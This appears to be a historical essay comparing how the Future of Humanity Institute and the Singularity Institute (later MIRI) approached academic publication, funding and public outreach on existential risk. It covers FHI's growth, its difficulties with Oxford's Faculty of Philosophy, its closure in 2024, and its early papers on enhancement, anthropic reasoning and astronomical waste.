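# Academic publication and public outreach at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute

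## The two institutes and their aims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at the University of Oxford, in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. The Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit founded in 2000, centred on the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist who worked outside the universities. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013. Both organisations wanted people to think seriously about whether humanity would survive its own technology, and both came to worry most about artificial intelligence.

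In the 2000s the risks from AI were hardly a recognised subject. As late as June 2010, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) thought these risks enormous and called it "a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but doubted that the Singularity Institute was a good use of a donor's money. The two institutes tried to get the risks taken seriously in different ways. FHI relied mainly on papers, academic books and Oxford's reputation, while the Singularity Institute relied mainly on conferences, online essays and fan fiction until it turned toward academic papers in 2011–2012 and mathematics in 2013. Because they were of similar size and worked in the same years, their histories allow a rough comparison of academic publication and public outreach.

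### Existential risk and Friendly AI

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, for example through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A pandemic that killed a billion people would fall under the wider heading of global catastrophic risk, but it would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. People had worried about human extinction long before 2005, but according to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, FHI added systematic study and a deliberate effort to build a research field. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006 and wrote its final report, acknowledges that this is an insider's judgement.

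Friendly AI was the Singularity Institute's name for a self-improving AI that reliably keeps humane values. A program that is good at designing programs could rewrite itself into a more capable one, which could then do the same. The goals of each new version would depend on the judgement of the previous one. The worry was that a small fault in the initial goals, or a small drift along the way, might end up in a machine far more capable than the people who would like to correct it. The Institute's staff told Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of GiveWell, in an interview that one of their main theoretical questions was how to build something that keeps changing its own source code while its overall goal stays fixed.

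Two features of academic publishing matter for a subject as unusual as this one was. Peer review, in which other specialists assess a manuscript before a journal or academic press accepts it, requires that such specialists exist. An edited volume is an academic book with chapters by different authors, whom the editors select or invite. An editor who thinks a topic is neglected can therefore ask someone to write about it without waiting for journals to publish work on it. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited one such book, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), to which Yudkowsky contributed.

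### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (often shortened to SIAI or SI in older sources) on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Singularity" here means the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes hard to predict. In its tax filings up to 2006, the Institute gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and it seems to have meant this literally. Foresight Institute's 2001 notice *Singularity Institute receives tax exempt status* describes a plan to design and teach a "seed AI" that would grow into the first machine intelligence beyond the human level. Open Philanthropy, a later funder, describes the founding mission more mildly, as helping humanity prepare for machines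 more intelligent than people. The filings and the notice are probably the better guide to that mission because they date from the time.

The Singularity Institute began as a project to build AI. Its stated purpose included the word "Friendly" from the first year, but Yudkowsky only concluded sometime between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Later mission statements reflected this change. According to Timelines Wiki, by 2010 the Institute aimed to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, to foster a research community around it, and to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology more generally. The last aim was similar to FHI's.

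For its first few years the organisation was, for practical purposes, one man. MIRI's *2013 in Review*, by its director Luke Muehlhauser, describes 2000–2004 as "just" Yudkowsky doing early research. Dmitriy Myshkin also led work on a programming language called Flare from 2001 until the Institute cancelled it in 2003, but the research was Yudkowsky's. The Institute grew after Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach. That year it held the first Singularity Summit, its annual public conference, and Yudkowsky began writing the Sequences, about a million words of online essays on how to reason well. Emerson left in early 2009 and Michael Vassar took over as president. Yudkowsky remained a research fellow throughout.

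In September 2011, Sotala, a supporter trying to decide where to give money, compared the two organisations in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (2011) and found that the Singularity Institute had paid salaries to only three people in each of 2008 and 2009. Its revenue was $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009. Its spending is less certain. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's review of the tax filings, found a surplus in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008, so spending in 2008 must have exceeded $426,000. It also concluded that the institute spent less in 2009 than in 2008. By February 2011 the staff put their expenses at about $500,000 a year, with four full-time employees, so about half a million dollars a year is a reasonable guess for the whole period.

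### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began as a three-year project, with money from a new school for interdisciplinary research at Oxford, and had a much wider remit than the Singularity Institute. In its founding announcement, FHI said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects" and listed four programmes. One dealt with global catastrophic risks. Two dealt with human enhancement, the use of science and medicine to improve things like memory, mood and lifespan, and with public attitudes to it. The fourth dealt with the impact of future technologies and was the only one to mention artificial intelligence by name, as an example alongside molecular manufacturing.

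FHI's first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of enhancement, and FHI worked on the part about cognitive enhancement. Sandberg recalls that three interests took shape over the first few years: enhancement and other technologies that might change the human condition, catastrophic and existential risks, and the methods needed to think about such uncertain matters. The hires matched these interests. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, Rebecca Roache came in 2006 to work on the ethics of enhancement and new technology, Rafaela Hillerbrand to work on decisions under risk, and Nicholas Shackel to work on theoretical ethics.

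Members of FHI had discussed the danger from AI for years, and it was among the risks that worried them most, but it became a core part of their academic research only around 2011. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009 and found that the chapter on AI was outgrowing the rest. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, and over that year and the next it hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers.

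FHI was no larger than the Singularity Institute. Sandberg puts FHI's early research staff at three salaried people besides the director. According to FHI's own report on 2008–2010, which Sotala quotes, the research staff was down to two people, Bostrom and Sandberg, for half of the two years.

FHI's budget can only be estimated. A reader of Sotala's comparison noticed that FHI had reported about £231,000 in donations for the year to September 2009 and had described donations as roughly half its budget, which implies a total of about £462,000 ($711,000). This is fairly consistent with Sandberg's figure of £1.3 million from the Oxford school between 2006 and 2012, or around £200,000 a year, for the other half. However, another reader, who was unsure of having understood the accounts, found that FHI had spent only £135,815 of its £263,113 budget in 2006–2007. FHI probably had somewhat more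 money available than the Singularity Institute in 2008–2009, but it is unclear whether it spent more.

### Opposite starting points

The two institutes had nearly equal staff and money but differed greatly in what they already had. One of Sotala's readers suggested in 2011 that FHI had started with academic respect and moved towards existential risk, whereas the Singularity Institute had started with existential risk and was moving towards academic respect. This is roughly right, but existential risk was in FHI's programme from the beginning, and FHI later moved towards AI. The academic respect was also more for Oxford than for the subject. Academic funders like a topic with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and Sandberg writes that at the start FHI had none of these. Its researchers felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic, sometimes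 on less relevant topics, to pay the bills.

The Singularity Institute could work on whatever it thought most important, but this freedom hurt its credibility. In a 2011 question-and-answer session, a critic who asked about the Institute's lack of rigour asserted that essentially no academics believed it was doing high-quality research, though this was one person's sweeping opinion. Karnofsky's view deserves more weight, because he agreed that an unfriendly AI would be an existential risk. He saw many impressive people loosely connected with the Institute, such as speakers at the Summit, but few who explicitly endorsed its mission and its ability to carry it out. The staff replied that some impressive people did endorse them, but accepted that an outsider could fairly wait for more evidence.

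Both organisations wrote papers and did public outreach. FHI named public engagement as an aim in its founding announcement, which also offered Bostrom for media interviews. In November 2006 it helped to start *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog on rationality and the future. Yudkowsky was among the early contributors, and the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, later took it over as his personal blog. When Yudkowsky launched the forum *LessWrong* as a successor in 2009, FHI lent its name as a sponsor, and both organisations later claimed credit for the site.

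The Singularity Institute did publish research. MIRI lists its public Friendly AI research for 2000–2012 as a few non-technical works, such as Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three "somewhat technical" papers by Peter de Blanc and Daniel Dewey (whom FHI hired). Muehlhauser adds that Yudkowsky had done much more research than he had made public. The institute also produced papers on wider questions, including work on arms control and on machine ethics that Carl Shulman presented at conferences on computing and philosophy in 2009.

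The two institutes differed in how they balanced academic publication and public outreach, but their work overlapped. Someone who first encountered these ideas on *Overcoming Bias* in 2007 was reading Yudkowsky on a blog that FHI supported. It would be a mistake to credit either organisation alone with introducing that reader to the ideas, and the same is true of many people who later worked on AI risk.

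### Four audiences

Each organisation could aim its work at academics, donors, possible recruits or the general public, and work that persuades one of these groups may not persuade another. FHI also advised governments and companies, but that matters less for this comparison.

Academics could add to the research, and their approval made it easier for others to take an interest. Sandberg describes building a field as a sequence: convince other researchers that the topic deserves study, show that progress is possible, develop research agendas, set up organisations, and with luck direct money towards them. The Singularity Institute came to want some of this too. In early 2011 Shulman and Anna Salamon were looking for places in the academic literature where the group's ideas might fit. The staff told Karnofsky that this was partly for prestige.

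Donors mattered to both institutes, but the Singularity Institute depended on very few of them. In 2007, three people, including the investor Peter Thiel, gave it $323,000. Its donors and potential donors wanted different things. According to its staff, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas, found none, and became a donor. Karnofsky accepted many of the same premises but still held back. He wanted evidence that the team had unusual ability, such as patents, publications or commercially viable inventions, and he doubted that its existing publications in philosophy were relevant. Even a very good essay, which might have been enough for Tallinn, could not have satisfied him.

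The Singularity Institute expected to need only a few very able recruits for a future team that would build a Friendly AI. Its staff searched for these people as part of what they called "evangelism", and also ran a fellows programme that offered promising visitors room and board and, in some cases, $1,500 a month. FHI recruited as a university does. One research fellowship drew over 170 applicants, a number no organisation could have counted on without Oxford's name. But academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, which steered some of its choices towards candidates whose work they could follow.

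The last audience, the general public, is by far the largest, and its attention is the hardest to connect to any result. An interested public might yield donors and recruits, and might make the subject less embarrassing. *SIAI—An Examination* argues that press coverage of the Summit would help experts who wanted to work on the problem but feared social condemnation. This is plausible, but the paper gives no example of an expert whom the coverage had helped in this way.

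## Choosing an institutional home

A university can offer a new subject money, a respected name and a place for people to meet. In return it expects the researchers to hire, publish and handle money much as everyone else there does. FHI accepted these terms in 2005, while the Singularity Institute stayed independent and relied on donors. For about ten years FHI seems to have had the better arrangement. After that the disadvantages of belonging to Oxford grew sharply, and the university closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

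Nearly all the evidence about this comes from FHI's side. In his final report, Sandberg admits several mistakes, but he had worked at FHI for eighteen years. The journalist Ough (2025) interviewed many former staff for *The Misfit Prodigy*, but Oxford answered his detailed questions with a short general statement.

### James Martin and the later funders

FHI started with money from one donor, James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small part of it paid for a few people at FHI for three years. Bostrom, who already held a postdoctoral post in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. FHI staff liked to say that Bostrom won Martin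 over while sitting next to him at a dinner, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point. Either way, it helped a great deal that he was already at Oxford, whereas Yudkowsky, who had left high school to teach himself, had no university development office to approach.

Martin also spoke up for FHI on his visits to Oxford. The interdisciplinary school that he funded, now called the Oxford Martin School, pressed its institutes to explain how their research could change anything in the world, and supported their policy work if they had a good answer. Sandberg gives these figures for FHI's main sources of money:

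| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | after 2014 | €2 million |
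| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

For 2005–2016 he divides the funding into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The first four rows have nearly the same proportions, so the split probably leaves out research grants such as the European Union's for the enhancement project. Those rows add up to about £4.2 million, or a little under £400,000 a year on average.

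The Singularity Institute's revenue in 2008 and 2009 was not very different from FHI's, but it had no funder like the Martin School, which committed money for several years at a time. It depended on a few donors, and losing any one of them would have hurt. Sandberg concludes from FHI's experience that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large amount of money. The Singularity Institute had few restrictions, while FHI, though more secure, had too little unrestricted money in its first decade to ignore other grants.

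The large sums came after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had made FHI famous. The 2018 grant alone was more than three times what FHI had received from the Martin School, Amlin and private donors in its first decade. The Oxford Martin School (2018) called it the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, but the grant's £13.3 million value was a maximum. The donors committed £6 million up front and earmarked further funds for recruiting staff.

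Belonging to the university eventually made it harder for FHI to use money that its Oxford work had helped to attract. According to Sandberg, a large part of the grant went unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to process new hires and later stopped FHI from hiring at all. He does not say exactly how much was left. EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*, a reference page on a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), puts Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI at over $20 million by July 2022. That figure is probably the amount awarded, and FHI must have spent considerably less.

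### What the Oxford name brought

Governments and international bodies regularly invited FHI's staff to speak. Bostrom addressed a United Nations committee in October 2015. Sandberg lists eight people from FHI whom the British parliament invited to present their work. Allan Dafoe, who led FHI's research on AI governance, spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, advised the UN Secretary-General's office. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted Ord's book on existential risk at the UN General Assembly in 2021. FHI also helped write a report that year on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and several junior researchers worked in government on secondment.

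Most of these invitations came after *Superintelligence* was published, so it is hard to say how much Oxford's name contributed. It probably helped, because a civil servant who had never heard of existential risk could see that Oxford employed the person talking about it. FHI also made some useful connections before the book. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, presented at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011, when DeepMind was new.

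The behaviour of FHI's own staff is better evidence, because they knew first-hand the problems that the association with Oxford caused them. When relations with the faculty had become very bad, they considered leaving the university, but Ough found that they were reluctant to do so because they valued the association.

Oxford also gave FHI a physical base. In its early years FHI shared offices with the university's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had a similar interest in how people should respond to radical change. Later, researchers in fields that barely existed could visit and find others working on the same questions. Bostrom did not require his staff to teach and tried to shield them from other academic duties. By Sandberg's account this protection was a large part of what made FHI work, and outside academics who merely admired the subject could not have provided it.

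The name seems to have impressed outsiders more than colleagues. An Oxford academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers there "didn't have much regard for" FHI. This is one person's impression, but it fits what happened later.

The Singularity Institute had to earn people's trust one at a time, and in 2011 it had not yet earned Karnofsky's. But an independent organisation could gain some academic standing by working with people who had it. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on catastrophic risks, and Bostrom later wrote a paper with him. The Singularity Institute gave up very little for this compared with what FHI gave up for its own standing.

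### Papers, grants and hiring

Much of the early pressure on FHI to write "academically legible" papers came from a shortage of money rather than from the university. Sandberg quotes FHI's explanation on *LessWrong* that it lacked unrestricted funds and so had to chase academic grants, which required work on less important topics. The writer worried that donors might hold this work against FHI, which would have left it even more dependent on grants.

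The European project on enhancement was an example. FHI's researchers produced the results that the funder required, while trying to keep some time for the questions they cared about most. Another example was the work for Amlin, which wanted to know whether an error in one of the few catastrophe models that insurers around the world relied on might hurt the whole industry at once. FHI studied this and in 2015 helped produce a way to score the risk. The work was useful and somewhat related to FHI's interests, but Sandberg thinks it was never a natural fit, and FHI passed it on to another group at Oxford.

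The pressure on FHI to publish in conventional ways eased as it attracted money with fewer conditions, but the hiring rules remained strict. FHI could almost never appoint a senior researcher whose discipline belonged to another faculty, which was a problem because it wanted computer scientists, biologists and economists. Sandberg writes that FHI also could not hire people without a conventional academic background, by which he means postdoctoral experience at an elite university. He adds that in some cases this effectively prevented it from hiring people from under-represented groups.

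Pay was another difficulty. Bostrom told Ough about a man with a law doctorate from Yale who came to FHI as an unpaid intern, did office chores, and later became a junior administrator on a very low salary because of the university's pay rules. FHI was lucky to find people who would accept such terms, and could not count on always finding them. A former member of the team said FHI also once lost a recruit because the faculty moved too slowly.

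The university also made it very hard to dismiss anyone, so FHI gave people contracts of two or three years and renewed only about 30% of them, by Sandberg's rough estimate. He defends this as a way of taking chances on unusual candidates. But many people must have had to look for another job soon after they had learned the subject.

The Singularity Institute could ignore all of these rules. It had built itself around Yudkowsky, who had no degree. Going by Sandberg's description of the rules, Oxford would almost certainly not have let FHI employ him. The institute could give promising visitors room and board for a few months without an appointment panel. It could also set out to build a superhuman AI, which it is hard to imagine a philosophy department stating as its purpose. It did not have to explain any of this to outsiders, but it also had no outside checks, and its own management was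 weak for much of this period.

### Three hundred and eight emails

FHI's administrators invented a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. Sandberg says it took that much work to get one small grant into FHI's account within the faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it.

The delays sometimes affected the research itself. In early 2020 FHI's researchers set up a Covid-19 forecasting project that advised officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led it, wanted to extend the forecasts to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. According to Ough, a philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to use it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. An independent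 non-profit could simply have signed a contract with the engineers, although it might have had more trouble getting officials to read the forecasts.

FHI also caused small administrative problems that someone in the faculty had to deal with. FHI staff used Gmail when the university wanted them to use Outlook, and they travelled without filling in risk assessments. Ough adds in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine version of his account, that FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges.

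Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran much of FHI's administration in the early 2010s, thought the institute had brought a good deal of this on itself, writing that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Carrick Flynn, who also managed relations with the faculty in later years, commented on the EA Forum as carrickflynn that he took Ó hÉigeartaigh's view seriously but would divide the blame differently. He compared the job to being caught between two belt grinders. Both men had several years' direct experience and still disagreed about who was more at fault, so an outsider should probably not be very confident either way.

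### The freeze and the closure

The underlying problem was size as well as manners. FHI grew from three salaried researchers and a director to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. By then it was larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". That difference is harder for a large institute to manage than a small one, because a large institute needs the faculty to approve dozens of appointments for people whose work the faculty does not particularly value.

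In late 2020 FHI learned that it could no longer hire or raise funds. Negotiations occasionally eased these restrictions, but by June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. Several former staff said relations had been getting worse since a new faculty chair arrived in 2018, and all those Ough interviewed believed the measures were meant to throttle their work. The chair declined to comment.

Some of FHI's attempts to improve matters made them worse. It asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy, and staff said this was badly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had founded FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated poorly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt,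 and Bostrom thinks it set FHI back by about a year.

In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996 and apologized for it, because he had heard a critic was about to publish it. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. The freeze had begun more than two years before he published the email, so the email cannot explain it. But the email may have made FHI harder to save, because the university barred Bostrom from contacting his colleagues during those months, and they could get no answers from the university without him.

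The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come to ask for his computer back.

Oxford has said very little about its reasons. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. In a statement reported by the student newspaper Cherwell in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, the university called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. The only specific reason comes from Bostrom, who told Ough that the university had said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI and had also said that the email played no part. Oxford has not contradicted this.

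Lack of capacity is a believable reason but probably an incomplete one, because the same faculty took on other institutes. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy's *Institute for Ethics in AI* dates that institute's launch to February 2021, only months after FHI's freeze began. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to do the most good and published widely in philosophy and economics journals, also worked at Oxford from 2018. The faculty therefore does not seem to have objected to AI or the long-term future as subjects. It more likely objected to FHI's size and way of working, and perhaps to the people in charge. However, a more conventional style did not guarantee a permanent home, as the Global Priorities Institute closed in July 2025.

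Sandberg accepts part of the blame. He writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty, and that it made serious mistakes in its communications because it misjudged how others would take them. He also thinks it relied on an informal structure for too long as it grew. He would advise a similar institute to find friendly people within the university who can explain each side to the other. But he does not say that FHI should have done more conventional research, and he still describes the last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy".

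Senior staff discussed handing the management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university, but none of these plans succeeded. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. That judgment benefits from hindsight, but if FHI had left then, it would have taken most of its staff, and its main funder might have been willing to follow.

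### What became of the people and offshoots

One part of FHI did leave the university in time. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, grew out of the programme that Dafoe set up at FHI in 2017. It was FHI's largest team when it became an independent non-profit in 2021. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. It left at that point because Dafoe had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind and the university would not let him hold both posts.

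GovAI raised money quickly. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and about $770,000 from two other funders, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Ben Garfinkel, who had also worked at FHI, now leads it. GovAI reports that its researchers have published in *Science* and other leading journals, and that former members have moved to governments, think tanks and the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that by 2021 people in the field could work without a university, though GovAI had spent its first years building a reputation at Oxford.

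FHI had much earlier helped to start a sister institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which began in 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh became its founding executive director. Other former staff went into industry. Jan Leike, for instance, helped develop the method of training language models on human judgements of their answers, and later worked on AI safety at OpenAI and then Anthropic.

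Most of FHI's researchers remained in the same field. Ough found that by 2025 Stuart Armstrong had co-founded a company trying to make safe AI, Eric Drexler was still working on AI strategy, and Sandberg had joined a new institute for futures research in Stockholm. Bostrom said he had had his "fill of academia". Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a new AI laboratory in the Faculty of Philosophy, with different staff and a promise of "big-picture thinking".

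Ord and some other former colleagues regrouped at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. It is in Oxford but does not belong to the university. Its legal form is closer to the Singularity Institute's than to FHI's, but its founders already had academic reputations and knew funders who cared about the subject. Bostrom had far less of either in 2005, so he probably could not have started the same way.

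## Publishing on an unrecognised subject

Even with Oxford's name behind them, papers on human extinction were hard to publish because journal editors could find few referees who knew the subject. FHI's researchers worked around this gradually. They first published on human enhancement, which moral philosophers were already debating, and wrote about catastrophes using methods that physicists and risk analysts already accepted. In 2008 they brought together specialists on many kinds of disaster in an edited volume and at a conference. Bostrom's book on the risks from AI, *Superintelligence*, followed in 2014.

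This probably looks more like a plan now than it did then. The stages overlapped, and enhancement came first partly because the European Union was paying for it. Bostrom had also written about existential risks before FHI existed, in a 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. This small online journal had started as an outlet for transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically improve human biology. It could publish a new term without much resistance, but most philosophers and policymakers would never have seen the term there.

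### Human enhancement as a way in

According to Sandberg, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007, with another 32 journal papers in preparation. That is roughly one paper or chapter a month for the director and each of three salaried researchers. According to Timelines Wiki, Hillerbrand and Shackel arrived only in December 2006, so the total probably includes short pieces and work by associates.

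Only a small part of this output seems to have been about existential risk. Sandberg gives no breakdown by topic, but the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) left a list of its key papers online when it closed, and only two from those years appear under existential and catastrophic risk. The list is selective, so we can't calculate a percentage from it, but the European project took up much of the staff's time, and some of the other work was far from FHI's main concerns. For example, one researcher, Guy Kahane, co-edited a book of essays on Wittgenstein that came out in August 2007.

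The work on enhancement could succeed on ordinary academic terms. In 2006 Bostrom and Ord published "The Reversal Test" in *Ethics*, one of the leading journals of moral philosophy. Many people think it would be bad to raise human intelligence by technical means. Bostrom and Ord suggest asking them whether it would be good to lower it. Someone who objects to both changes must think that the present level is about the best possible, and should be able to explain why. If they cannot, their objection may come from status quo bias, a preference for things as they are. A referee could assess this argument without having an opinion about the far future.

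By 2011 FHI's most-cited article was an overview of cognitive enhancement that Bostrom and Sandberg had published two years earlier. FHI was by then leaving the field. Sandberg writes that academics and the public were still very interested in it, but that the debate had settled into fixed positions and the likely effects of enhancement over the coming years looked minor compared with those of catastrophic risks and AI. FHI had spent much of its first five years on the subject, and the resulting publication record must have helped when its researchers wrote about stranger subjects.

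### Borrowed methods

Bostrom had already written a book on observation selection effects, the biases that arise because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. In December 2005 he and the physicist Max Tegmark applied the idea to doomsday in a one-page article in *Nature*. Some physicists had wondered whether a particle accelerator might set off a disaster that destroyed the Earth. One reply was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying it. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that anyone able to consider the question must live on a planet that has survived, however common such disasters are.

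They therefore looked at when the Earth formed. If disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprising if disasters were common. From this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that natural disasters of this kind strike a given planet less often than about once in a billion years. The result was reassuring, and an editor could treat it as astrophysics.

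Ćirković, an astronomer who later became an FHI research associate, developed the idea further with Sandberg and Bostrom in "Anthropic Shadow" (2010). Suppose a type of catastrophe happens in a given period with probability P, and if it happens, humans will later exist with probability Q. People looking back will then find such a catastrophe in their past with probability PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to about 9%. Anyone who estimated P directly from the geological record would therefore underestimate it by a factor of more than five. The paper appeared in *Risk Analysis*, whose editors chose it as the best of the year.

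Another paper from the same year, "Probing the Improbable" by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, dealt with the chance that a safety argument is simply wrong. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the disaster, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious mistake. If a mistake would mean the risk was really one in a thousand, the chance of both a mistake and a disaster is one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Ord and his colleagues applied this reasoning to the safety assessments for particle accelerators and found them somewhat flawed, but did not conclude that the accelerators were dangerous. They had presented the work at FHI's conference in July 2008, a few weeks before the Large Hadron Collider started up.

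These papers showed that researchers could write rigorously about human extinction, but none of them was about AI. There was no geological record of machines more intelligent than people, and no official safety report on them for FHI to correct.

Less conventional work was harder to place. "What is a Singleton?", in which Bostrom discussed the possibility of a single agency making the most important decisions for the whole world, appeared in *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations*, where political scientists were unlikely to look. In "The Future of Humanity", Bostrom (2007) complained that people often treated the subject as idle speculation. Publication could also be slow. He circulated the complete draft of that paper in 2007, but it did not appear in an edited volume until 2009.

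FHI also published its own series of technical reports, for papers that were too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interests for a journal. Its *Archived Papers* lists 26 of them. One of the first was a long study by Sandberg and Bostrom of what it would take to copy a human brain into software, which helped to start a small research field. Another report, "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), presents a model in which competing teams neglect safety to be first to build a powerful AI. A journal published it three years later.

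When the University of Oxford had to show that this research was good, it cited where the work had been published. In *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study for the 2014 national assessment of university research, the university says that the journals and publishers concerned do not publish work below an internationally recognised standard. This is weak evidence about any particular paper, but FHI could make this argument to people who knew nothing about the subject, which the Singularity Institute mostly could not do at that time.

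### Why extinction should come first

The methods papers did not explain why anyone should work on human extinction rather than a problem such as malaria, and FHI relied mainly on two papers by Bostrom for that argument. The first, "Astronomical Waste", came out in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* in 2003, before FHI existed.

Bostrom begins by estimating how many people could live if humanity settled other stars. Our supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars. If each supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and every second of delay in settling the stars would mean the loss of about 10¹⁴ potential lives. A utilitarian, who wants to maximise total happiness, might conclude that technology should advance as fast as possible.

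Bostrom argues that this is a mistake, because a delay loses only a small part of a very long future, while extinction loses all of it. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of its value. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth as much as avoiding a ten-million-year delay. Any realistic delay would be far shorter, so a utilitarian should care much more about safety than about speed. Bostrom accepts that speed also matters for someone who counts only people who already exist, because some of those people might die before new medicine could save them.

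Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (*Global Policy*, 2013) shows that the argument does not depend on settling space. Suppose that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, each for a century. That makes 10¹⁶ lives, so reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

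He also argued, without relying on utilitarianism, that because people do not yet know what is most valuable, they should try to keep humanity in a position to find out. To show how neglected the subject was, he included a chart in which academic papers on dung beetles far outnumbered those on human extinction.

An obvious objection is that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value can justify almost anything. Bostrom had himself described this problem in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. If the risk of extinction this century is several per cent, as many at FHI believed, humanity does not need to rely on tiny probabilities to justify taking it seriously. But the objection is harder to dismiss for a single donor or researcher, who may have only a tiny chance of preventing extinction.

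"Astronomical Waste" seems to have influenced at least one very large funder. The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study for the next national assessment in 2021, quotes a programme officer at Open Philanthropy who wrote that the paper was an important factor in the organisation's early interest in the long-run future. Oxford had an interest in collecting such statements, and Open Philanthropy was by then FHI's main funder, but a funder has little reason to falsely credit a philosophy paper from 2003.

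### *Global Catastrophic Risks*

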